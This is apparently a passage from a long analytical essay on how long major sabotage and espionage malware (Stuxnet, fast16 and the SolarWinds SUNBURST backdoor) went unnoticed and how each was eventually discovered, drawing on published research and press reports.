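Two of the Windows flaws that later versions used had also been exploited or published before anyone knew of Stuxnet. In November 2008 a variant of the Zlob malware exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, but researchers identified the flaw only after finding it in Stuxnet. In April 2009 the security magazine Hakin9 published details of a flaw in the Windows printing service. Version 1.001 was using it two months later, and Microsoft issued a fix in September 2010, 17 months after the article. Following up either case would have closed off one way the later versions spread, but it would not have revealed the sabotage or affected version 0.5.

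A much more direct signal came from an engineer at Neda Industrial Group, an Iranian company that installed control systems. Stuxnet had infected Neda on 7 July 2009. On 22 July the engineer, who called himself Behrooz, wrote on a Siemens user forum that all the PCs at his company were producing the same error in a Step 7 file. Zetter recounts in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* that Behrooz suspected a virus was spreading on USB sticks. When he used a USB stick to move files to a clean computer, that computer developed the same error, but when he used a disc, it did not. His colleagues ran virus scans and found nothing, and the discussion shows no sign that they solved the problem.

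No one has confirmed that Stuxnet caused Neda's errors, but the company, the date, the USB sticks and the Step 7 file are all consistent with it. If it did, this first alarm included the correct explanation and came 330 days before VirusBlokAda's report.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, were counting centrifuges at Natanz. Zetter's figures imply that 4,920 were enriching uranium in June 2009, 4,592 in August and 3,936 in November. (Her text gives 4,092 for June in one place, but only 4,920 fits the decreases she reports, and it is also exactly 30 cascades of 164.) All three totals are whole numbers of cascades, so they show how many cascades were in use, not how many centrifuges had broken. In January 2010 the inspectors noticed that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate. According to Rhysider, their cameras had recorded staff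 taking centrifuges apart and removing large amounts of equipment.

The inspectors were there to monitor the nuclear programme, and these observations didn't point to a computer program. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* acknowledges that trouble with the IR-1 was usually attributed to mechanical and operational problems, but concludes that Stuxnet could have caused the losses. The link between Stuxnet and the losses is still an inference. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers were infected and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Zetter cannot tell whether the decline came from the new version or from lasting damage by the old one. The plant also didn't appear to be failing in every respect, since daily production had risen by 20% and held steady through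 the summer of 2009.

### The crashing computers in Iran

Stuxnet was discovered through problems with ordinary Windows computers, not with the centrifuges. *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011) is Eugene Kaspersky's interview with Sergey Ulasen, who worked at VirusBlokAda at the time. A customer in Iran had reported computers that crashed and restarted at random. Ulasen first suspected the Windows settings or a conflict between installed programs, and asked the support staff to find out what was on the machines.

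He changed his mind when he learned that many other computers on the customer's network had the same fault, including some with a fresh installation of Windows. A bad setting or a conflict between programs could not easily explain that. He concluded that the cause was malware. Because the normal scans had found nothing, he thought it probably had a rootkit, software that hides files and activity from the rest of the system.

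The case got this far partly because the partner in Iran who reported it, an experienced security specialist, was a friend of Ulasen's. When neither he nor technical support could solve the problem, he messaged Ulasen. They spent part of a Saturday on the phone while Ulasen was at a wedding. The following Monday, Ulasen connected to one of the computers remotely and, after a good deal of work, found the files. In the interview, he wondered how things would have turned out if the two had not known each other.

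Stuxnet probably caused the crashes. Ulasen says it did, and the same fault appeared on many infected machines, but he doesn't explain how Stuxnet caused it. Version 0.5 included a driver that deliberately crashed the computer 20 days after installation to restart it. That driver can't explain these crashes, because the malware Ulasen found used Windows flaws and stolen certificates, which only the later versions did. It is much more certain that the crashes led to Stuxnet's discovery, since Ulasen found it by investigating them.

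### From a Windows flaw to the centrifuges

VirusBlokAda could tell at first that the malware was unusually sophisticated, but didn't know what it was for. Stuxnet spread on USB sticks through the shortcut flaw, which affected even fully updated computers. Its drivers had a valid digital signature from Realtek, a hardware maker, and the analysts concluded that someone had stolen Realtek's certificate. They wrote to Microsoft and Realtek but got no proper response. Ulasen then published the details on VirusBlokAda's website and on a security forum, and the journalist Brian Krebs reported on them. Andreas Marx, an acquaintance in the industry, put Ulasen in touch with Microsoft's security team.

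Microsoft issued a fix for the shortcut flaw on 2 August, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics Book Review* notes that it would have been natural for everyone to move on to the next threat. VirusBlokAda did not have the staff for a thorough analysis, but a handful of researchers elsewhere kept studying Stuxnet.

One of them, Frank Boldewin, was the first to notice that the program looked for Siemens software used to monitor industrial plants. By 19 July Siemens was investigating. The next day Symantec began to monitor traffic between infected computers and the attackers' servers. On 6 August it reported that Stuxnet could place code on industrial controllers and hide it there. By the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

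On 16 September Langner's team published its conclusion that Stuxnet's target was Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Langner Group's *Stuxnet analysis*, nobody wanted to believe this for months. Symantec released its own long analysis two weeks after Langner's team published. The summary in the revised edition of February 2011 still gives "a gas pipeline or power plant" as examples of the target, although a later page suggests that the groups of 164 devices in the code could be cascades of centrifuges. The motor speeds also supported the centrifuge explanation, because they matched those of the IR-1.

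On 15 November 2010 Langner published his finding that the code fed recorded data to the controllers. Symantec confirmed it in an update on 11 February 2011, according to The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011). In September, the infection logs had been "largely useless" because Symantec had too few samples to compare, according to its *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*. By the February update it had 3,280 samples and could trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

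Researchers still misunderstood how Stuxnet's two attacks were related. The versions from 2009 and 2010 contained the code for the valve attack, but a missing function kept it from running, and Symantec thought it looked unfinished. Langner's team first assumed that both attacks ran together, and then that the simple speed attack had come first and the more complicated valve attack had followed. Symantec's discovery of version 0.5, announced on 26 February 2013, showed that the valve attack had come first. It was complete in that version, and the attackers later disabled it. Langner thinks that without the later versions, which were much easier to spot, researchers might never have found the earlier one.

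The Iranians apparently learned much of this from foreign researchers. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team did no tests of its own in 2010 and followed his publications instead. Researchers still do not know how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed.

### Why the later versions spread so widely

Version 0.5 spread only through infected Step 7 project files, which engineers passed on by USB stick or email. Version 1.001 could spread in six ways, including through USB sticks with no project files on them, shared network folders and the flaw in the printing service. The 2010 versions also exploited the shortcut flaw. The worm eventually reached computers in more than 155 countries, and there are three main explanations of how this happened.

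The best-known explanation for Stuxnet's escape from Natanz is that it was a mistake. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), based on accounts from participants in the program, reported that a programming error allowed the worm to get out. David Sanger, the newspaper's reporter, said in an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the error let the worm reach an Iranian engineer's computer. According to ProPublica, it was unclear who had made the error, but some American officials blamed Israel. Zetter told Rhysider that the Israelis had added the new spreading methods, apparently without telling the Americans, who were angry about it.

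The technical evidence contradicts the story that the worm escaped from Natanz. In Langner's version, the engineer's laptop caught the worm from an infected controller, but he points out that a controller held only the sabotage code, which could not infect a computer. *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that Liam O'Murchu of Symantec concluded from the logs that all the infections began outside the plant. The logs cover only about an eighth of the machines that Symantec had counted by September 2010, but none of the published evidence from them supports an outbreak that started at Natanz. The officials may have been wrong about where the spread began but right that it was unintended.

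Another explanation is that the attackers needed the worm to spread in order to reach its target. They could not reach the plant's controllers over the internet, and Langner suggests that they had lost the ability to plant the program directly on the computers of people who worked there. They turned to contractors instead. The first five organisations they infected included several companies that installed control systems, whose staff might carry the worm into Natanz on a laptop or a USB stick. Symantec also thought that self-replication may have been necessary to find a computer used to program the controllers, and that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere as a side effect.

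This explains why the attackers added the new methods, but not why one infection spread so much further than the others. The March 2010 version accounts for 69% of the recorded infections, while the April version was almost identical but spread far less. The attackers released the March version at a single company, Behpajooh. They also infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and May 2010, but those infections spread little further. *Stuxnet* (2014), a study by Eugene Kaspersky's company, found that the likely reason was the next company infected. On 24 April 2010 the worm passed from Behpajooh to what was probably Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had many computers and dealt with dozens of other firms. From there it reached thousands of machines within two or three months. Chance therefore played a large part. Kaspersky also mentions errors or design flaws, but does not say what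 they were.

Langner adds a third possibility, that the attackers had become less worried about exposure. The later versions used stolen certificates and several Windows exploits that would draw any antivirus researcher's attention. They also still contained the disabled valve attack, which later became the best evidence of the target. Infected computers reported their names and addresses to the attackers' servers, so the attackers must have expected to see outsiders' computers among them. Langner speculates that someone may have seen an advantage in showing the world what such a weapon could do, though he thinks it goes too far to say that the attackers wanted to be caught.

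Other features suggest that the attackers still cared about secrecy. Stuxnet hid its code on the controllers, spread only within local networks and by removable drives, and deleted itself from a USB stick after three infections. The officials' anger, if accurately reported, also suggests that they were not indifferent to exposure. The need for greater reach is the best supported of the three explanations, because it accounts for both the new methods and the choice of contractors as the first victims. The attackers may have accepted more risk as a result, since they could not extend Stuxnet's reach without some exposure.

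Stuxnet was harder to hide when it spread more widely. Version 0.5 could spread for at least 19 months without anyone recognising it. Version 1.100 infected its first computer on 23 March 2010, and Ulasen's company reported the malware 86 days later. Zetter told Rhysider that without the added spreading methods "we might still not know about this". That seems plausible, although more changed than the number of infected machines. The Windows exploits and stolen certificates that helped the worm spread also convinced the analysts that they had found something important, and Ulasen would have had no reason to look without the crashes.

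### The lag from each possible start

The table uses 17 June 2010, the date of VirusBlokAda's report, as the date of recognition. Ulasen must have realised slightly earlier that he was dealing with malware, but the interview gives no dates.

| Start | To recognition (17 June 2010) | To identification of the target (16 September 2010) | To the announcement of version 0.5 (26 February 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
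| Server registration, 3 November 2005 | 1,687 days | 1,778 days | 2,672 days |
| Upload of version 0.5, 15 November 2007 | 945 days | 1,036 days | 1,930 days |
| First infection with version 1.001, 23 June 2009 | 359 days | 450 days | 1,344 days |
| First infection with version 1.100, 23 March 2010 | 86 days | 177 days | 1,071 days |

The best estimate of the discovery lag is 945 days, or about two years and seven months. The 1,687-day figure is too long because it includes preparation. The 359 days from June 2009 cover only the later campaign, though this was the best figure available until Symantec found version 0.5. The lag was longer than 945 days if the attackers released version 0.5 before the upload, but closer to two years if they first used it in mid-2008, as the introduction to Zetter's excerpt implies.

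Recognizing version 0.5 itself took 1,930 days from the upload, more than five years. The date on which it was programmed to stop spreading had passed more than three and a half years earlier, but copies remained unnoticed on people's computers. In the year before the announcement, Symantec detected a small number of them around the world, inside old Step 7 project files.

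## fast16: sabotage software from 2005 described in 2026

fast16 was a Windows program that spread through the computers of a single site and falsified the results of physics simulations run on them. Slow machines gave away the Morris worm and crashing ones gave away Stuxnet, but nobody has found a similar complaint about fast16. The people who recognised it were searching through old malware, and they published their findings in April 2026.

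### The same wrong answer on every machine

The main file, svcmgmt.exe, looked like an ordinary background service. It carried instructions in Lua, a small scripting language, and a driver called fast16.sys that ran inside the operating system. According to SentinelLABS, the service searched for other computers on the network, copied itself to them through shared folders and started itself there, relying on weak or default administrator passwords. Symantec, which published its own analysis in May 2026, found that the service checked each address and stayed within the local network. The service also looked for 18 security products, most of them firewalls, and normally did not install itself if it found one.

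The driver loaded when the computer started and inspected program files as Windows read them. It ignored any that lacked a text marker left by Intel's compiler. It compared the rest with 101 rules, each describing a short sequence of machine instructions. When a rule matched, the driver changed the code on its way into memory. Most of the changes only redirected the program. One inserted a long block of arithmetic that rescaled the program's numbers.

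Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, took this block apart in Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026). It worked in stages:

1. It waited until one quantity in the simulation had grown to five times an earlier value, and meanwhile kept track of the peak of another.
2. It then calculated two thresholds, which stayed fixed for the rest of the run.
3. Below the lower threshold, it let the true result through.
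4. Between the two, it reduced the result along a straight line.
5. Above the upper threshold, it returned a constant.

Santamarta could not tell what the quantities were. The code's settings included the numbers 60, 48 and 19, and he published the resulting curves in case a reader recognised them. Symantec's analysis supplied the answer a few weeks later. The numbers are densities in grams per cubic centimetre, and the tampering began at 30, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion bomb. In such a bomb, explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction can start. (The 19 fits too, since it is roughly the density of uranium that nobody has compressed.)

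In one of the simulation programs, the code first checked that the user had chosen one of three standard formulas for high explosives. Once the density passed 30, it reduced the stresses in the material, which represent its pressure, linearly, on course to reach 1% of the true value at a density of 60. The pressure was therefore 5% too low at a density of 31.5, 10% too low at 33, and about half the true value at 45. Other versions distorted their output more. One cut it to a tenth as soon as an input value fell between 30 and 65, and kept it there.

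David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, said in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. The errors were that small only near the start of the tampering, so SentinelLABS's description of them as "small but systematic errors" is only partly right.

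It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. Symantec's researchers told Zero Day that the false pressures would make a successful design look like a failure. But when Symantec ran a tampered simulation up to a density of 33, the material compressed more than it should have, presumably because it resisted less, and that could make a design look better than it was. Symantec's report leaves both possibilities open, along with a third, that the results stopped making sense.

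An engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer would probably have got the same wrong answer, because fast16 had spread across the network. However, a computer with one of the 18 security products would normally have stayed uninfected and given the right answer. A physical experiment could also have exposed the error, but Albright believes that Iran, the most likely target, had by then given up such tests and relied on simulations alone.

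### The programs it altered

SentinelLABS turned the driver's rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Very few files matched even two patterns, and those that did came from three products. Symantec later confirmed one of the three and added another.

| Program | Use | Evidence | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA | Crashes, impacts and explosions | Matching file from October 2003; Symantec traced what the altered code did | Confirmed |
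| AUTODYN | Similar to LS-DYNA | Symantec found matching code and a check for text that appears in the program | Confirmed |
| PKPM | Design of buildings, mainly in China | Ten matching files, nine with compile dates, all later than the driver | Weak |
| MOHID | Water and coastal modelling | One matching file, from October 2002 | Weak |

The earliest dated PKPM file is from December 2005, more than four months after the driver, so the attackers can't have written their rules from any of the dated files. An older version may have contained the same code, though. Short instruction sequences can also recur in unrelated programs built with the same compiler. Symantec notes that some of the rules may belong to other simulation software, and its researchers told Zero Day there may be one more target they could not identify.

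At first, LS-DYNA was only a candidate. Santamarta found that a version from around 2005 matched several of the patterns and seemed to fit the code's logic, but he said he had no solid evidence. The case became strong when Symantec showed that the altered code responded to the numbers LS-DYNA uses for particular explosive models.

### A search for old Lua code

SentinelLABS says its researchers made the discovery while investigating whether several advanced espionage programs, including Flame and Project Sauron, had a common source. These programs all had a Lua interpreter built in. Compiled Lua code begins with the same four bytes, so the researchers searched collections of malware from the mid-2000s for those bytes and other traces of Lua. They found no common source, but they did find svcmgmt.exe.

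It contained a file path ending in "fast16.pdb", of the kind a compiler leaves behind for debugging. The path belonged to a driver, which was odd in a background service. The name had already appeared in public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on what to do. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

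Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne gives a different order of events in NPR's *Can computer hackers get inside your mind?*, saying he noticed the strange line in the leaked list first and then went looking for the file. Zero Day also puts the leak first and dates his discovery of the file to 2019. The accounts are consistent if he already knew the name when the Lua search found the file.

Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 8 October 2016, according to Anti-Abuse, or in October 2017, according to Zero Day. SentinelLABS wrote in 2026 that the upload was nearly a decade old, which fits the earlier date better. When SentinelLABS published its report, still only one antivirus engine flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

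According to NPR, Guerrero-Saade worked on the file for many nights after it was found, but could not work out its purpose and turned to other projects. In early 2026 he wanted to test AI tools on a hard problem, so he asked another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, to try them on the file. Kamluk decided that he could not judge the tools' answers without knowing the solution, so he spent about two weeks analysing the program himself and then had several AI models check his work. Zero Day describes a larger role for AI, reporting that the two researchers used it to determine what the code was for.

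The researchers may have understood how fast16 spread well before that. One of the detection rules in SentinelLABS' report is dated 7 April 2025 and includes names from the decrypted Lua code, such as "build_wormlet_table". Unless the year is a mistake, the researchers knew they had a worm a year before they published.

### Who made it, and against whom

The code itself is the firmest evidence of when fast16 was made. Its three main parts have compile dates of 6 June, 19 July and 30 August 2005. Attackers can forge such dates, but these agree with one another and with the rest of the evidence. The program was written for Windows 2000 and XP, its driver cannot run on Windows 7 or later, and the matching copy of LS-DYNA is from 2003. Separately, The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) reports that the leaked Shadow Brokers material was probably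 stolen in 2013, so the NSA very likely knew the name fast16 by then.

The leaked list does not prove that the United States wrote fast16. An NSA team called Territorial Dispute collected signs of other countries' hacking tools so that American operators could avoid them. The list covered Russian and Chinese groups, allies, and even Stuxnet, which the team added in 2010 to help with the clean-up after the worm had spread. Under other entries, the team told operators to withdraw or seek help, but under fast16 it told them to do neither. This suggests that someone at the agency knew what the driver was and did not want operators to look into it. The driver could have belonged to the NSA or to an ally. When NPR asked whether fast16 was theirs, the NSA and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny it, and the Israeli military did not reply.

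SentinelLABS also found markers from a version-control system that Unix programmers used in the 1970s and 1980s. Such markers are rare in Windows code from that period, and SentinelLABS takes them as a sign of experienced engineers from a government or military background, though the markers don't identify which government.

The evidence for an Iranian target is circumstantial but fairly strong. Albright points to the timing, the focus on uranium, the access the attackers needed, and academic publications showing that both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN were used in Iran in those years. He doesn't rule out North Korea or, less probably, Syria. Guerrero-Saade also mentions North Korea, but knows of no programme other than Iran's that was sabotaged in this way at the time.

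SentinelLABS also cites reports that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in work that the 2015 nuclear agreement prohibited. A review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) finds that many Iranian studies probably broke the agreement's ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices. But it describes those studies as recent, so they cannot show what Iranian scientists were running in 2005.

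Iran may not have had a full weapons programme to sabotage. A 2007 US intelligence assessment concluded that Iran had halted it in 2003, whereas Israeli and German agencies believed that it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks work continued on a much smaller scale. But the attackers' choice of target depended on what they believed in 2005, and he says that intelligence agencies then thought the programme was active.

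There is no public evidence that fast16 caused damage. Guerrero-Saade is sure that the attackers used it, because otherwise he could not have found it. But Zero Day suggests that the Shadow Brokers may have uploaded the file themselves, in which case it need not have come from a victim. The driver list is better evidence of use, because its purpose was to identify files on computers that the NSA had broken into, but it doesn't show where those computers were or whether anyone relied on a false result.

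### The lag, and whether anyone noticed

The date of the first infection is unknown, so the table counts from the compile date of svcmgmt.exe. It uses 2019 as the date of recognition because by then Guerrero-Saade had the file and knew the name from the NSA's list.

| Counted from | To recognition (2019) | To the public description (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile date, 30 August 2005 | 13 to 14 years | almost 20 years and 8 months |
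| Upload to VirusTotal, October 2016 | 2 to 3 years | 9 years and 6 months |
| Shadow Brokers leak, April 2017 | about 2 years | 9 years |

If Zero Day's date for the upload is right, the figures in the second row are a year shorter. Researchers did not understand fast16 until May 2026, when Symantec identified the uranium simulations, and they still don't understand it completely.

The discovery lag may be longer than the first row suggests. Symantec divided the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different version of the simulation software, and thinks the attackers added the groups over several years as their targets changed versions. If so, the surviving file is a late version of fast16, and the first infections came before August 2005. But fast16 cannot have been working for all of the 20 years. It sat inactive and unexplained for much of that time because the Windows systems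 it needed had gone out of use.

The order of the rule groups is also the only hint that a victim noticed something wrong. A group for an older version of the software comes after the group for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the engineers, puzzled by their results, went back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted it too. If so, the engineers noticed a problem and traced it to the software, but not to tampering. Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as a second team that had never upgraded.

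The discovery of fast16 depended on somebody uploading the file, a thief publishing the NSA's list, and a researcher being curious enough to connect the two, not on anything the engineers saw. An archive search cannot find a program that nobody has submitted, so finding fast16 does not show how many similar programs remain unknown. SentinelLABS suspects that some are already in the archives, filed as old curiosities.

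## SolarWinds: a compromise found by one of its victims in 2020

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service got into government and company networks through an altered update to Orion, a program that the Texas company SolarWinds makes for monitoring and managing computer networks. The security company FireEye discovered the altered update that December while investigating a break-in on its own network. Three other teams had already looked into suspicious activity on an Orion server that year, and two of them had contacted SolarWinds about it.

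### From the break-in to the altered update

SolarWinds' chief executive said the attackers were inside the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote in January 2021 that it did not know when or how they had got in.

The first known changes to Orion date from October 2019. Unit 42 found two copies of the software from that time with altered code but no backdoor yet. This was probably a rehearsal, which showed the attackers that they could change the product without anyone at SolarWinds noticing.

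A software company compiles and packages its source code on a build system, then adds a digital signature, which shows customers that the file came from the company and that nobody has changed it since. The Orion component with the backdoor had a genuine SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020, so the attackers must have inserted their code before the company signed it. According to a reader's comment on *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), a blog post by the security expert Schneier, they swapped a file before SolarWinds compiled the update and suppressed warnings that might have exposed the change. Because SolarWinds unwittingly signed the malware, the attackers did not need stolen certificates, which Stuxnet's makers had used.

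Meanwhile the attackers were acquiring internet domains for their servers, most of them between December 2019 and March 2020. Some of these domains were older, which made them look more respectable. Unit 42 therefore dated each takeover by a later change in the domain's record rather than by its original registration.

SolarWinds signed several altered updates between March and May 2020 and posted them on its website. Administrators installed them expecting the usual bug fixes and performance improvements, as WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* describes.

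### What the backdoor did on a customer's server

FireEye named the backdoor SUNBURST and explained how it worked in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Orion loaded the altered component as one of its normal plug-ins. SUNBURST then checked how long the file had been on the computer and did nothing further until 12 to 14 days had passed. An administrator who tested the update on a spare machine for a week would have seen nothing wrong.

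After the wait, SUNBURST looked for antivirus and analysis tools. fast16 had made a similar check, but SUNBURST was more persistent. If it found certain tools running, it stopped and tried again later. It disabled some other tools by changing their Windows settings.

If nothing stopped it, the backdoor looked up an internet address. Computers do this all the time, using the domain name system (DNS) to turn a name such as example.com into a numeric address. SUNBURST looked up names ending in avsvmcloud.com, a domain the attackers controlled. The first part of each name encoded an identifier for the victim and the name of its internal network, so the attackers could tell from the look-up alone whose network they had reached.

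If the attackers' server answered with certain IP addresses, SUNBURST shut down and did not start again. Another kind of answer directed it to a second server, which could make it copy files, run programs or restart the machine. FireEye thought the attackers probably used this system to choose their targets.

SUNBURST disguised its traffic with the second server as messages from the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate part of the product. The server scattered its commands through long identification codes in replies that looked like harmless data about software components. The backdoor stored what it learned about the network in Orion's own configuration files. It also waited a random time between look-ups, from a minute to nine hours, so its activity did not follow a regular rhythm.

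At the organisations they chose, the attackers used SUNBURST to bring in further tools, then moved around the network with real users' passwords. They gave their own servers the same names as the victim's computers and mostly connected from addresses in the victim's country. Sometimes they replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it, and put the original back. Once they could log in like an ordinary user, they removed their backdoors. FireEye called this some of the best operational security it had seen in a cyberattack.

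SUNBURST was hard for the usual tools to detect. It was too new for pattern matching, and anomaly detection would have had to pick out traffic that resembled Orion's own, from a server that normally communicated with equipment all over the network.

The attackers did leave traces, however. Their servers revealed their borrowed names in security certificates that anyone scanning the internet could read. Logins from one computer to many others under several accounts are also fairly unusual. In December 2020 FireEye advised organisations to search for both signs, but few customers had a reason to look before then.

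### Recipients and targets

SolarWinds had 300,000 customers. SecurityWeek reported that the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, that 18,000 customers may have used the compromised products. The attackers broke further into only a small fraction of those customers. Senator Collins's office cites a White House count of at least nine federal agencies, and The Washington Times (2021) gives a total of nine agencies and 100 companies.

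On those figures, the attackers exploited about 0.6% of the possible installations. This percentage is rough because the 18,000 is an estimate of how many may have used the software. The count of victims may also include some whom the attackers reached another way, since the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported on 19 December 2020 that it had evidence of break-ins that did not start with Orion.

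The backdoor probably went undetected for longer because the attackers used it against few targets. SUNBURST did not copy itself from machine to machine, so it never caused the kind of overload that exposed the Morris worm. At most customers it did little beyond its look-ups. The attackers went further in only about a hundred networks, which limited how many defenders had a chance to notice them.

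### Three investigations of the same server software

The earliest known sighting of SUNBURST was at the US Justice Department in late May 2020, about two months after SolarWinds signed the first malicious update. The department was using a trial version of Orion, and its staff noticed the server communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. Wired revealed this in 2023, citing unnamed sources, and Schneier quotes its report at length.

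The department asked Mandiant, a security firm that FireEye owned at the time, to find out whether someone had hacked the server. It also brought in Microsoft. The investigators suspected that hackers had broken into the server directly, possibly through a flaw in Orion, and asked SolarWinds for help. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a flaw. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July without an answer, and a month later the department bought Orion.

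Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’* reports that the Justice Department had previously given 24 December 2020 as the date when it learned of the hack, and suggests that the department tried to keep the earlier sighting quiet. But the December date could be honest, since the department had seen the traffic in May without knowing what it meant. In July 2021 the department announced that the hackers had got into employees' email accounts at 27 US attorneys' offices, according to ChannelE2E, a trade publication.

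Volexity, a company that investigates computer break-ins, found the same attackers three times at one US think tank. The blog post *Volexity news* (r-dube, 2021) dates the incidents to late 2019, early 2020, and June and July 2020. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers had already gone undetected for several years by the time of the first incident. In the second, they stole a user's password, along with a secret key from the system that asked for an additional login code. They used the key to generate valid codes and read the user's email. Volexity's president, Steven Adair, said in BloombergQuint's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* that his team kept forcing the hackers out, only to see them come back another way.

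The first two break-ins probably could not have led Volexity to SUNBURST, because they seem to have happened before customers received it. The third was a real opportunity. Volexity concluded that the attackers had probably come in through the think tank's SolarWinds server, but it could not work out how. Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020) quotes Volexity as saying it was therefore "not in a position to report" the circumstances to SolarWinds. According to a longer quotation in the comments on Schneier's post, another reason was that the machines had restarted several times before Volexity arrived, and much of the evidence in their memory was gone.

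On 29 September 2020, a backdoored Orion server at Palo Alto Networks looked up avsvmcloud.com. On 5 October the server made a second connection and downloaded a program, which the company's own security software identified by its behaviour and blocked. According to Unit 42, staff isolated the server, investigated, and concluded that the attackers had taken no data. They told SolarWinds what they had observed. Unit 42 later wrote, "We thought this was an isolated incident."

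### Why none of them found the backdoor

In all three cases, the investigators had found the right server and knew or strongly suspected that someone had attacked it. They did not know that the attack had arrived in an official update, or that thousands of other organisations had installed the same update.

One reason was that the evidence was divided. SolarWinds heard about two of the cases, from the Justice Department's investigators and from Palo Alto Networks. Volexity's suspicion would have been a third report about the same product in less than five months, but Volexity didn't report it because it lacked proof. The three cases together would have looked much more alarming than each did alone.

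The Justice Department's investigators were also looking for a mistake in the program that an outsider had exploited, but SUNBURST was code the attackers had deliberately added. If they inserted it only when SolarWinds compiled the update, the company's stored source code would have looked clean. To find it, someone would have had to take apart the finished product that customers received, and its valid signature gave them little reason to distrust it.

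Each organisation could also return to normal without explaining exactly how the attacker had got in, because its immediate job was to protect one network. Volexity could remove the hackers from the think tank's network, and Palo Alto Networks had stopped the attack on its own network before any harm was done.

In his testimony to two committees of the House of Representatives, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), FireEye's chief executive suggested another obstacle, that organisations are reluctant to share information about attacks because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. He proposed a confidential system like the one in American aviation, where people can report safety incidents anonymously and without punishment. Such fears may well slow reporting in general, but they do not explain these cases very well, because the Justice Department and Palo Alto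 Networks both approached SolarWinds, and Volexity gave a different reason for not doing so.

### The second phone at FireEye

In late November 2020 FireEye's security team looked into an alert about an employee's account. Someone had registered a second phone to receive the codes that staff needed, along with a password, to log in to the network. Mandia told the committees that this happens often when a popular new phone comes out, so the alert could easily have been innocent. The team still asked the employee, who had not registered a new phone, so somebody else was using the account. *FireEye Breach Discovery*, r-dube's summary of press reports, adds that the intruders already had the employee's user name and password.

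By then the attackers had been in FireEye's network for several months, much longer than a typical dwell time. Mandia told a Senate committee that they were not active every day, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They might spend three hours on FireEye's systems one day and return for a couple of hours a week later. He thought this was because they were also busy with dozens of other organisations.

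More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation almost around the clock for several weeks. They soon found signs of a foreign intelligence service. The intruders looked for specific information and people, and used a combination of techniques that FireEye had not seen before. They also stole tools that FireEye used to test its customers' defences. On 8 December the company announced the break-in and released more than 500 countermeasures in case someone used the stolen tools.

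FireEye still did not know how the attackers had first got in. Its staff followed nearly every lead until only a few were left, one of which pointed to a SolarWinds server. They then decompiled all of the company's Orion software, searched it for hidden code, and found SUNBURST. FireEye confirmed the finding and told SolarWinds on 12 December. By Mandia's account, this part of the search followed the public announcement, so it took no more than about four days.

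### Why FireEye got further

FireEye's expertise helped, since few organisations can take apart a large commercial program and recognise a few hidden routines in it. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, because FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant had worked on the Justice Department's case six months earlier, and that investigation ended without an answer.

FireEye had better evidence than Volexity. Before the attack, FireEye had installed tools to record activity on its network, so its investigators had detailed records of what the intruders did. When Volexity reached the think tank, repeated restarts had already erased much of the evidence it needed.

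FireEye also had more reason than Palo Alto Networks to spend weeks looking for the cause. It knew that the attackers had moved through its network and taken valuable tools, and it could not be sure of keeping them out until it knew how they had got in. Palo Alto Networks had blocked the attack on its network and found no loss.

The decision to decompile all of Orion probably mattered most. The Justice Department, the think tank and Palo Alto Networks all had infected copies of Orion that someone could have examined in the same way. FireEye decompiled the software only after running out of more ordinary explanations, and it had the people to spare. It was also looking for an implant, while the Justice Department's investigators had suspected a flaw.

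Chance also played a part. FireEye's tools had not detected SUNBURST during its months on the company's network. The alert came when the attackers later registered a phone to a stolen account. If they had found another way to log in, or if the security team had assumed that the employee had bought a new phone, FireEye might not have started investigating when it did.

### What became clear after the disclosure

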